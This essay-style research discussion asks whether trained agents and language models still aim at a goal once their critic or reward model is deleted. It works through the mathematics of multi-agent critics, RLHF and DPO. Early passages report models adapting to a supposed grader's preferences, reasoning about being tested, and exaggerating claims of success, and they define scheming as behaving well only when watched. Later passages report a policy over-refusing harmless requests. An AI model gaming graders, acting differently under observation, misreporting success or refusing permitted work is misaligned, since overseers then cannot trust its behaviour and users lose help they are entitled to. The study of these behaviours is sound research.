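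The flexibility of the behaviour is also disputed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), an online essay, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. Its author finds that many bad habits of coding models look like reflexes. A model can acknowledge that a user hates exaggerated claims of success and then go on making them. If it were trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, that information should have changed its behaviour. One of the researchers behind the o3 experiments objected in the comments that the models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The essay's author agreed, adding that the same model can have both tendencies and that the context determines which appears.

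Turner's account roughly predicts reflexes. The o3 results fit it less well, because a reflex for breaking promises should not depend so heavily on what the model has just learned about its grader. The blanket claim that training does not make models aim at reward now looks too strong for language models after long reinforcement learning. There is not yet a clear counterexample to the narrower claim that they will not come to value the reward signal above everything else.

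### Aiming at reward with and without a grader

Turner's argument and the critic argument can both lead to the conclusion that the running system does not aim at reward, but they depend on different facts. Turner's depends on what reward does to the weights. His reasons would still hold if engineers left the critic attached and continued training for years, but the critic argument would lose its second premise, that the critic is removed.

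The two views also differ about training. According to the critic argument, the joint goal existed during training and disappeared afterwards. If Turner is right about the actors, they were not aiming at joint return even during training, so they had no such goal to lose. Deleting the critic leaves every action probability unchanged, so whatever the actors were aiming at when training ended, they are still aiming at when execution begins.

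A policy can therefore fail to aim at reward even while a critic or other grader is present. Turner's robot puts trash away because of the trash, even when the trainer is ready to press the button. Halfway through training, a Dec-Tiger actor's joint return is still being measured, but the actor's inputs are sounds from behind two doors and a record of its past actions. Measuring the return doesn't make the actor aim at it.

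A model's belief about a grader can guide what it writes even when the grader doesn't exist. Højmark and colleagues tested models with a fictional grader that preferred single quotation marks, and no reward depended on the model's choice during the test. Yet in one published transcript, a late o3 checkpoint recalled the grader's supposed preference in its written reasoning, from a belief stored in its weights, and then used single quotation marks throughout.

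Such reasoning can also persist after a real grader is gone. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how often models reason about scoring or monitoring that is not part of their task. During the o3 training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on such tests. Reasoning about grading more broadly also rose, and later safety training reduced it unevenly. The rate of such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% on a task that invites the model to falsify logs, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. When the rate falls, the researchers cannot yet tell whether the model has stopped having such thoughts or has only stopped writing them down.

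This kind of reasoning about an assessment is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns that Schoen and Nitishinskaya sampled. The model showed no awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases, and as far as anyone knows, no assessment was taking place.

A policy sometimes changes its behaviour when oversight is gone, but the change depends on whether it believes that oversight is gone. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that does what its developers intend while it believes that they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not. A schemer would therefore go on behaving well if engineers removed every monitor without its knowledge. It would misbehave if they secretly kept the monitors but convinced it that they were gone.

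For teams, much depends on what the actors are. Turner's original reasoning fits a small network that starts from random weights and sees only local observations, because it has had little chance to form a concept of a critic. A language model already has a concept of graders when it joins a team, so a coding agent might still write whatever it expects a team-wide grader to score highly, even months after its critic was deleted. Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. Researchers would give two copies of the team opposite beliefs about what the joint reward favors, set those beliefs against what the users want, and see whether the agents follow the reward or the users' wishes.

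Even a clear negative result would leave open whether the team has a joint goal. Turner's robot doesn't aim at reward, but it does aim at getting trash into the can. Similarly, two Dec-Tiger agents could be indifferent to their score and still be trying together to open the safe door.

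## The view that the critic never held the goal

The argument about the discarded critic starts from the premise that, during training, only the centralized critic represents how well the team as a whole is doing. But the critic may never have held the joint goal. If so, removing it took no goal away, whatever the actors aim at. The mathematics of training gives this view considerable support.

### A forecast that depends on the actors

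The reward function and the discount factor define J before training starts, but a critic's correct output changes whenever the actors change. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two Dec-Tiger agents that listen twice, after which each opens the door that its own clues suggest is safe, guessing if the clues are tied. Each clue is right 85% of the time. The team loses 2 points for each round of listening. It gains 20 points if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and loses 100 if they open different doors.

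This pair's expected undiscounted return is −16.175, mainly because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time. A pair that never listened and always opened the left door together would get 20 points half the time and −50 the other half, for an average of −15. At the start of an episode, an accurate critic would therefore output −16.175 for the first pair and −15 for the second, although the reward function is the same for both.

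The learning rule also adjusts the critic's weights to make its estimates accurate, not high. When a team plays badly, the correct estimate is low, and training moves the critic's estimate towards it. Only the actors' update makes actions with higher estimates more likely.

One-step games are an exception to the first of these points. If an episode ends after a single joint action, there is no later play to predict, so an accurate centralized critic outputs the reward for that action, regardless of who the actors are. The critic then contains a copy of the reward function, and the idea that it holds the team's objective is most plausible in this case.

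The word "only" in step 1 causes a separate problem. In the independent actor-critic method, each agent trains with its own decentralized critic, which also estimates the team's return. A team of four agents trained this way has four estimates of joint return and no centralized critic.

### Why both kinds of critic give the same average update

A breakfast game in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) shows how the two kinds of critic are related. One agent chooses cereal or pickles while the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns the team 3 points, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. Suppose the second agent picks at random. The first agent's decentralized critic has no information about the drink, so it learns that cereal is worth 1.5. A centralized critic outputs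 3 for cereal with milk and 0 for cereal with vodka, which also average 1.5 over many rounds.

The same relation holds in any Dec-POMDP:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The left side is the value that agent i's decentralized critic learns. The right side is the centralized value averaged over the other agents' histories and actions, which are hidden from agent i, weighted by how probable they are given what agent i has seen and done.

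Lyu and colleagues prove this with the Bellman equation, which requires a value to equal the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected next value. The decentralized value satisfies its Bellman equation by definition. Averaging the centralized value's Bellman equation over the hidden quantities gives the same equation, so the averaged centralized value satisfies it too. The equation can have only one solution. Applying its right-hand side to any two candidates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, but leaves solutions unchanged, so the gap between two solutions must be zero.

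The result for the actors follows in two steps. The average update to agent i with a centralized critic is

E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ] = E[ E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ] ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

because the factor ∇ log πᵢ depends only on agent i's own history and action, and so stays constant while everything else varies. By the relation above, the inner average is Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ). The right side is therefore the average update with a decentralized critic, and both are proportional to the gradient of J with respect to agent i's weights.

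Averaging over the partners happens with either critic. A decentralized critic learns the average during its training, so the actor receives a steady 1.5 for cereal. With a centralized critic, the actor receives a mixture of threes and zeros that is averaged gradually in its weights, which makes its updates noisier. The extra variance grows with the variance of Q(h, a) among the situations that look identical to agent i. In another of the researchers' examples, two agents each guess a random bit that only the other can see, and the team scores 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A decentralized critic always outputs 0, while the centralized critic's output has a variance of 50, and none of that variation helps either agent guess better.

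Averaging the centralized critic's output over the other agents' possible actions before updating an actor can remove part of this noise, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes for games with hidden information. The actor then receives a signal closer to the one a decentralized critic would have supplied.

A critic's inputs matter more than its location. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the relation to agents whose own critics receive messages. If the messages carry complete and correct information from every agent, the centralized value equals the average of such a local critic's estimates. "Centralized" then describes how much information goes into the estimate and doesn't identify whose goal it is.

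### What the theorem assumes

The proof concerns exact values, so it applies to critics that have become fully accurate for the current actors. Lyu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Real critics lag behind the changing actors, and decentralized critics usually lag further. The actors must also choose actions at random from their own probabilities, and the data must come from their current behaviour. The 2021 proof further assumed fixed-length histories whose distribution had stopped changing, and the same policy design for every agent. The later proof doesn't need a stable distribution because it weights each history by how often and how early it occurs.

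COMA's counterfactual average is compatible with the theorem if its critic takes histories as input, because the average, like V(h), doesn't depend on the action the agent chose. MAPPO fits the theorem less exactly. Its first update from a batch of experience follows the basic rule, but later updates are limited according to the sign of each individual advantage, and averaging before applying the limit can give a different result from averaging afterwards.

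The theorem fails for critics that see only the true state. Suppose each Dec-Tiger agent has heard the tiger on the left twice. The four clues make it 99.9% certain that the tiger is there, and if the agents listened once more, they would both then open the right-hand door. Lyu and colleagues put the value of opening that door at 19.93, so listening first is worth about 18 after its cost. A state-only critic outputs −18.175 for listening, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. Averaging over the two possible states cannot correct the error, because the output is the same for both. Adding the histories to the critic's inputs removes the bias but makes the updates noisier still.

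MADDPG is outside the theorem for a different reason. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) describes MADDPG's actors as deterministic, so there are no action probabilities from which to compute the term ∇ log πᵢ. Instead, training moves each agent's action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

A similar equality does hold in an idealized version. If values are exact and smooth, and the partners' actions depend only on their own histories, then the slope of an average is the average of the slopes:

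∇ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ ∇ Q(h, a) | hᵢ ]

where ∇ is now the slope with respect to aᵢ. But MADDPG as people use it departs from this in several ways. It trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so the average partly reflects how the partners used to play. Its critic also needs accurate slopes, which is more than accurate values at the actions taken. And Lyu and colleagues class it with the state-based critics, although they think the resulting bias was negligible in its original test environments, where little was hidden. So the equality isn't established for MADDPG in practice. Even so, the slope only reflects what would happen if this agent altered its action slightly while the others did not. It doesn't point the agent to a distant joint action that would require everyone to change at once.

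### The Climb Game

The Climb Game is a one-step game with two agents and three actions each. Claus and Boutilier introduced it in 1998 to show how hard cooperation can be for separate learners. The team's rewards are as follows:

| | Agent 1 plays first action | Agent 1 plays second action | Agent 1 plays third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
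| Agent 2 plays third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents play their first action. Suppose that training begins with both choosing at random. For agent 1, the average values are:

- first action: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- second action: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 ≈ −7.7
- third action: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ 3.7

Agent 1's decentralized critic learns these three numbers, and the updates push the agent towards its third action. A centralized critic learns all nine entries of the table, including the 11. But when agent 1 tries its first action, agent 2 plays its own first action only a third of the time, so agent 1's updates use a mix of 11, −30 and 0 from the critic, which again averages −6.3. Agent 2's average values are about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it also moves towards its third action.

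As each agent becomes less likely to play its first action, the other has less reason to try its own. Researchers call this action shadowing, because the partner's present behaviour hides the value of a good action. If agent 2 split its remaining choices equally between its other two actions, agent 1 would do better with its first action than with its third only if agent 2 played its first action more than about 65% of the time.

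In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that teams with either kind of critic settled on the third actions, for a reward of 5. A single controller choosing for both agents always found the actions worth 11. The teams could have improved by changing one agent's action at a time. If agent 2 had switched to its second action, the reward would have risen to 6, and if agent 1 had then done the same, it would have risen to 7, where no further change by one agent would have helped. Presumably the actors were already choosing their third actions too consistently to try others often enough.

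Decentralized REINFORCE, which uses no critic, would have made the same updates as training with an accurate centralized critic if neither method subtracted a baseline. The updates would have matched after every round, not only on average, because REINFORCE multiplies each update by the reward the team received, and in this game an accurate centralized critic outputs exactly that reward.

Training in this game could therefore replace the centralized critic with three numbers per agent, or use no critic at all. The game also shows that a team can train with a correct record of its best joint action and make no use of it, because each actor receives the values in the critic's table only as an average over what its partner currently does. This is a problem for the claim that the critic held the joint goal, since the critic contained a perfect copy of the team's reward function and training still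 led the team to a reward of 5.

A defender could reply that people also fail to reach goals they hold, and that the Climb Game is deliberately harsh. That is fair, but a person who fails to reach a goal has usually tried to reach it. The critic's entry for the best joint action influenced the actors only through its share in the average.

The limitation comes from the usual update rule, not from centralized critics as such. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) analyses a rule that raises the probability of only the joint actions that the critic scores highest. With an accurate table of the Climb Game, a rule that kept only the best of the nine joint actions would make both agents' first actions more likely from the start. Agent 1's decentralized critic could not support this update, since it ranks the third action highest. A plain log of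 joint actions and rewards could, because the reward of 11 would be the highest there too.

### How the two kinds of critic compare in practice

The experimental results mostly match the theory. Lyu and colleagues compared the two kinds of history-based critic, using 20 runs per method in most environments, and reported the results mainly as learning curves. The two kinds performed similarly on a range of standard tasks, including pushing small boxes, hunting prey and fighting battles in the computer game StarCraft.

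Where the two did differ, the decentralized critics usually performed better. In three navigation tasks, some runs with a centralized critic had trouble reaching the best solution, while the runs with decentralized critics reached it reliably. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, the centralized critic fell behind when the researchers enlarged the grid from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12. In Dec-Tiger, teams with a centralized critic stopped listening and learned to open an agreed door on the first step. With the rewards given above, that earns −15 on average, slightly better than listening twice and then acting on separate clues. Teams with decentralized critics learned to coordinate better.

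Lyu and colleagues also cite work on independent PPO, in which each agent runs the PPO algorithm with its own decentralized critic. In that work, the agents performed strongly without centralization, and a centralized critic made learning worse in some cases.

Another task, Move Box, shows action shadowing over many steps. Two agents can push a heavy box to a near target for 10 points or to a far one for 100, and the box moves only if both push. Teams with either kind of history-based critic settled for 10. Only the team with a state-only critic, which can bias updates and lacks the theorem's guarantee, reached the far target. The researchers suggest that this critic's errors may have moved the actors away from the poor solution.

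The choice of critic still matters despite these results. State-only critics did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios that the researchers ran with COMA, while critics given both state and histories had a clear advantage in a predator-and-prey task. Lyu and colleagues recommend the second kind for an unfamiliar task, despite its higher variance, because it is easier to train accurately. Two methods with the same expected update at every point can still produce different teams because their noise and errors differ.

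### The argument restated with the reward signal

Someone who accepts all this can rebuild the argument with the reward signal in place of the critic. Its account of what it takes to hold a goal and its conclusion stay the same, but the first two steps become:

1. During training, only the reward signal determines what counts as success for the team.
2. At execution, the reward signal no longer affects the agents.

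The new first step is far better supported than the old one, because every training method discussed so far uses the shared reward, with or without a critic. The new second step is true of any team whose actors are frozen and do not observe their reward.

A drawback of the restated argument is that the critic no longer plays any part in it. Suppose two laboratories arrive at the same actor weights, one using a centralized critic and the other using independent PPO. The original argument implies that the first team lost its joint goal when its engineers deleted the critic, and that the second team never had a joint goal because it never had a centralized critic. This difference would be strange, since the teams are identical and the same reward shaped both, and the restated argument avoids it by treating them alike.

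But the restated argument also applies to a single robot trained with REINFORCE, and to almost any policy that runs with fixed weights. So it is now a general claim about trained policies, close to the one Turner's critics and defenders dispute. It also does not settle whether the trained weights contain an aim of their own, which only tests of the actors could show.

Training still depends on the critic for some things, most importantly for assigning credit over time. The reward function scores one step, whereas J covers the whole episode, so the training program has to connect an early action with a reward that may arrive a hundred steps later. REINFORCE has to wait until the episode ends, but a critic gives an estimate immediately. This helps most when rewards are rare, as in the long language-model tasks that Amato reports. The critic can also affect which of several possible teams emerges,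 as it did in Dec-Tiger and Move Box.

A centralized critic may also be the only readable record of what the team could have achieved. An engineer who inspected the critic from the Climb Game before deleting it would learn that the team had converged on a reward of 5 when 11 was available. Deleting the critic destroys that information unless the training logs preserve it, but the actors never contained it.

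### Whether preferences sit in the critic or the actor

People have debated a similar question about humans. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an online essay from early 2023, proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic in the brain. The essay, written by someone who has worked on computational models of the brain's reward system, cites evidence that dopamine behaves much like a critic's error signal. For example, if a red light always comes on three seconds before a mouse gets food, the dopamine response gradually shifts from the food to the light. The essay suggests that the same system also assigns value to abstract ideas such as freedom, but acknowledges that there is no direct data on this.

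The proposal matters for AI because a critic might be an easy place to set a system's goals. Developers could get a system to think about human flourishing, then raise the value its critic assigns to that thought.

A commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite his reward system, but it would be wrong to say that he prefers it. In his view, the critic governs what the actor learns, and his avoidance of heroin is learned behaviour that contradicts how the critic would respond if he took the drug. His reward circuitry, isolated from the rest of his brain, would therefore not provide enough information to work out his values. He said that the actor stores the fact that he doesn't value heroin, as a result of his life so far, and that it would also reflect the change if he became an addict.

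He also compared the critic's signals to a trail of breadcrumbs that leads a learner towards useful habits. Evolution did not require people to value the breadcrumbs themselves, so giving an AI a high reward for something is not a simple way to make the AI prefer it.

The essay's author agreed that the actor controls much of our behaviour and that habits can run without the critic. But he argued that the actor does what the critic trained it to do, so "the critic is in charge, minus generalization errors". He also thought that the critic takes part directly in deliberate choices. When someone considers heroin and imagines withdrawal and a ruined life, the critic estimates how bad that outcome would be. If those consequences don't come to mind, the critic's prediction that heroin will feel wonderful may determine the choice. He expected the addict's new preference to appear in both actor and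 critic, probably in the critic first.

The commenter's example is somewhat loose, because he moves between the reward system, which responds to the drug, and the critic, which predicts that response. An accurate critic for someone who had tried heroin might well predict the misery along with the pleasure. Still, the example resembles the Climb Game, in which the critic gave its highest score to a joint action that the team did not choose. In both cases, a high score from the evaluating part of a system isn't enough to make the whole system pursue what was scored highly.

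The author's best reply depends on a critic that assesses imagined outcomes before a person acts, so removing it would change what the person decides. The reply does not apply to the teams, because the critics of COMA and MAPPO score only actions the actors have already chosen, even during training. If preferences belong in a critic because it helps make decisions, these critics never held the team's preferences. Agents trained with VDN or QMIX would then be closer to the author's picture of a human being, because they compare action values before every move.

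## Reward models, the same removal in single-agent training

Developers who train a language model on human feedback also use evaluators that the finished model doesn't need. One network scores the model's answers, and a second usually predicts those scores. This case is easier to analyse than a team because there is only one policy, and we can derive exactly what an ideally trained policy retains from the network that scored it.

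### From comparisons to a released model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers and keep a frozen copy, called the reference model. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark which one they prefer.

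These comparisons train the reward model, a network that takes in a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). Developers often build it from the same language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. Its training assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, it predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The learning rule adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same prediction, so comparisons can show only how much better one answer is than another answer to the same prompt.

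Next, the policy, which starts as a copy of the reference model, writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ ln( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ]

Here π is the policy, ρ is the reference model, and both averages are over the policy's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could shift toward strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

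After training, the developers can release the policy alone. It answers a prompt by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from its own probabilities, without calculating a score.

Like the centralized critic, a reward model is used in training and left out of the released system. Deleting either one changes none of the policy's probabilities, and those probabilities may already contain much of the reward model's information about what people prefer. The released policy may therefore still have the goal of giving answers people prefer. The argument about the discarded critic would imply that it doesn't, because only the reward model represents those preferences during training.

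### The reward model and the value network

Most of the RLHF systems that Rafailov and colleagues discuss train the policy with PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to teams. PPO also has a critic, the value network. The policy may choose hundreds of tokens before the reward model can score the complete answer, so the value network estimates the final result from the text so far. If its estimate rises from 1 after the first sentence of an answer to 2.5 after the second, the second sentence gets credit for the increase.

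PPO training therefore uses two evaluators, and the released policy runs without either. The reward model stands in for the objective, and the value network predicts how well the policy will meet it. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), developers use the reward model to train both the value function and the policy. The correct predictions for the value network change as the policy changes, as they do for a centralized critic, but the reward model's score for a finished answer stays the same.

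The centralized critic's closest counterpart is thus the value network:

| | Team with a centralized critic | Language model trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| What defines success | Reward function in the simulator | Reward model and drift penalty |
| What forecasts success | Centralized critic | Value network |
| What the forecaster takes in | All agents' histories, the true state, or both | The same text as the policy |
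| What runs afterwards | Several actors, each with its own history | One policy |

Comparing the discarded critic to a discarded reward model overstates the critic's role. In single-agent training, as in a team, developers could drop the critic halfway through, switch to REINFORCE, and use the reward model's scores directly without changing the definition of success.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that theorists often treat a whole answer as a single action. Nothing follows that action, as in the Climb Game, so an accurate critic would output the reward itself, and the critic and the reward model coincide. They differ again when the analysis treats each token as an action.

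### Reading the reward back from the policy

The drift penalty has a useful mathematical consequence: it gives the training problem an exact solution. For a single prompt, and leaving x out of the notation, training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

where the sums run over all possible answers. Give each answer the weight ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), call the total of these weights Z, and divide every weight by Z so that the results add up to one:

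π★(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln[ π★(y) / ρ(y) ] + β ln Z

If this expression replaces r(y) in the training objective, the objective becomes

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π★(y) ]

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum measures how far π is from π★. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π★ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

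With the rearranged equation, anyone who has the optimal policy and the reference model can calculate the reward of every answer, apart from the term β ln Z, which depends only on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, the reward model scores them 3 and 1, and β is 2. The weights are 0.2 × exp(1.5), or about 0.896, for A and 0.8 × exp(0.5), or about 1.319, for B. They add up to 2.215, so the optimal policy gives A with probability 0.405 and B with probability 0.595.

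Suppose the developers have deleted the reward model. For A, the log-ratio is ln(0.405/0.2), and multiplying it by β gives 1.41. For B, the same calculation gives −0.59. The difference is 2, the same as between the two deleted scores. Adding β ln Z, which is 1.59, to each value recovers the scores themselves, 3 and 1.

That last term can't be recovered from the log-ratios alone. If both scores had been 10 points higher, β ln Z would have risen by 10 too, and the optimal policy would have been the same. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β ln Z as a kind of value function for the reference model. β times the log-ratio is then a reward minus a value, which resembles the advantage used to train an actor. *From r to Q* shows that this also works for single tokens. If V is the best result obtainable from a given stretch of text after subtracting the penalty for drift, then β times a token's log-ratio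 equals the token's reward plus the change in V it causes.

An ideally trained policy therefore preserves the differences in reward between answers but not the overall level. Comparing its probabilities with the reference model's shows that A is 2 points better than B, but not whether A is any good. The lost level is the single-agent counterpart of what step 1 of the critic argument was about, measuring how well the team is doing.

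Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses this identity for training. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio and trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so β ln Z cancels. DPO needs no reward model or value network. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO keeps the drift penalty implicitly, through the reference model.

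DPO raises the same problem for the reward-model version of the argument as independent PPO did for the critic version. In the two-answer example, PPO and DPO could produce identical models, although only PPO uses a reward model that is removed after training.

### Why a recoverable reward is not yet an aim

The identity holds exactly only for an optimal policy. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the log-ratio gives the reward for which the actual policy would have been optimal, which may differ from the reward model used to train it.

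The calculation also needs the reference model and β, neither of which the released policy contains in a usable form. In the example, the optimal policy gives B more often than A, even though A has the higher reward, because B was much more probable under the reference model. Someone with only the released policy might conclude that training had favoured B.

The answers also have to be ones that training covered. Anyone can still compute a log-ratio for an unfamiliar prompt, but the reward model never shaped it directly, so the result shows how the policy happens to generalize.

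Even when all these conditions hold, a matching reward proves little about what a policy is trying to do, because one always exists. *From r to Q* shows that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward function over tokens, including models never trained on feedback and models with random weights. If having a recoverable reward were enough to have an aim, even these models would be aiming at whatever they wrote.

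*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in an experiment. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is generally believed to be very hard. The researchers trained a language model with one billion parameters on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect, so that its log-ratio would be higher for the correct one. On new networks, the log-ratio picked out the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model built from the same language model. When they asked the language model to produce routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

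They explain mathematically how this can happen. Training can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ = β. A reference model that writes a correct route once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to judge routes perfectly and still need hundreds of millions of attempts to write a correct one.

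Someone who thinks the policy has absorbed the goal can reply that the model has the goal but lacks the ability to achieve it. A chess player may be trying to win even when she can't find a winning move that she would recognize if shown. This reply is reasonable, but on the representational account from step 3, a goal also has to steer behaviour. In this model, the score that an outsider can compute has almost no effect on the model's answers.

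The recovered reward can also depend on a reply's wording instead of its meaning. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The log-ratio ranked the original replies perfectly, but when the researchers paraphrased them, it ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly. Separate reward models trained on the same data ranked all of them correctly.

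That is an extreme case, with only four replies of each kind in training. With ordinary chat data, the log-ratio again tended to do worse than a separate reward model on paraphrased or translated answers, but it did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Still, a score that reverses when someone rewords the answers is a poor candidate for the aim of agreeing with people.

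### Recovering rewards from trained models

If training leaves traces of the reward model in the policy, researchers should be able to reconstruct the reward from the policy's behaviour. The general technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be a good choice.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried it on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to write less toxic text, using a reward model they had built for the purpose. Then they set that reward model aside and trained a new scoring layer to rate non-toxic text, like the models' output after training, above toxic text, like their output before it. On a separate set of sentences, the recovered scores distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller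 model and 89% for the larger.

The researchers also used the recovered reward to train fresh copies. In the smaller model, it cut the estimated probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, while the original reward cut it to 6.7%. Neither reward had much effect on the larger model, where the probability fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the recovered reward and to 22.2% with the original.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The recovered rewards classified toxicity slightly better than the original reward model did. A faithful copy ought to share the original's mistakes, so the new scoring layer had probably learned something about toxicity directly from text the researchers had sorted into toxic and non-toxic. But the original training still mattered, because when it had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model dropped to 50%, no better than guessing.

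In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the recovered scores more directly with those of the original reward model. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B with five different reward models. Their reconstruction method used only answers sampled from the model before and after training. For each prompt, a new network received one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and had to pick out the trained model's answer. If the trained policy were optimal, the identity implies that the best score for this task would be the deleted reward divided by β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

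The rankings from the recovered and original rewards had correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Given two answers, both rewards scored the same one higher 84 to 88% of the time. Beigi and colleagues then trained new policies from the earlier model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original trained policies and preferred the new ones in 46 to 49% of cases, so it rated the two about equal in quality. Simply imitating the trained model's answers did worse, at 38.5%.

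So a policy's behaviour can preserve much of a reward model's ranking, as well as its faults, after the developers have deleted the reward model. Reward models often give high scores to long or very cautious answers, and policies learn to exploit this. Beigi and colleagues broke the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in answers already known to exploit such faults. They found 22 features for length, which covered wordiness, restating the same point, needless caveats and padding with lists. They found another 19 for excessive caution, mostly stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

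One of their policies refused 23.4% of harmless requests, and removing the reward model would not have lowered that rate. Further training that penalized the suspect features reduced it to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The features belong to the recovered reward network, though, not to the policy. They describe what the policy's answers have in common, and the policy need not contain a separate preference for each. The method also needs 100 to 500 examples of known faults, so it is less useful for exploits nobody has thought of. Like the log-ratio, it requires access to the model from before training.

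There is also no single reward to recover. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of their reward after each of 60 rounds of training and examined eight good ones. All eight separated toxic from non-toxic sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. Beigi and colleagues accept the same limitation and say their method only needs a reward that explains the change in behaviour. Such a reward is enough for auditing a model, but it does not show which of the possible rewards, if any, the model is pursuing. Tests that change what a model believes about its grader are better evidence on that point.

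### Keeping the evaluator at run time

Some systems still use an evaluator when they answer users. The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers to each prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

In the earlier two-answer example, the reference model writes A 20% of the time. If it writes four answers and the reward model picks the best, the user gets A unless all four are B, so the probability of A is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the engineers remove the reward model and show the first answer instead, the probability immediately drops back to 20%. If they reverse the reward model's scores, the user gets A only when all four answers are A, which happens about once in 600 prompts.

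Deleting or reversing the reward model after PPO training has no effect on the trained policy. Changing the evaluator in the best-of-n system does change its output, because that system, unlike the team, uses an evaluator at run time. On the representational account, there is a good case that the best-of-n system has a goal that would disappear with the evaluator. However, the goal would belong to the whole system, because the network that writes the answers is the same with or without the reward model.

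Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with best-of-n. For single-turn dialogue, best-of-n stopped improving at about 128 answers per prompt, and DPO did about as well with one. They considered best-of-n impractical even for moderate n because generating that many answers to every query takes so much computation. Training can be seen as doing that work once, in advance.

A critic can also be used after training. Since a value network predicts the result of an unfinished answer, a search program can use it to compare several openings and continue only the promising ones. *From r to Q* cites earlier systems that guide generation with value functions in this way, including one that uses tree search. Removing the value network from such a system leaves only the policy's own probabilities to guide generation, so unlike removing MAPPO's critic, it changes what users read.

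DPO may make a separate evaluator unnecessary. The identity implies that an answer's log-probability under an optimal policy rises with its reward and with its probability under the reference model. Searching for a highly probable answer therefore also means searching for a high reward, with the drift penalty included. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, and reported a meaningful improvement over the same DPO model's ordinary output. Engineers could switch off this search, but they couldn't delete the evaluator and keep the policy, because the same network serves as both.

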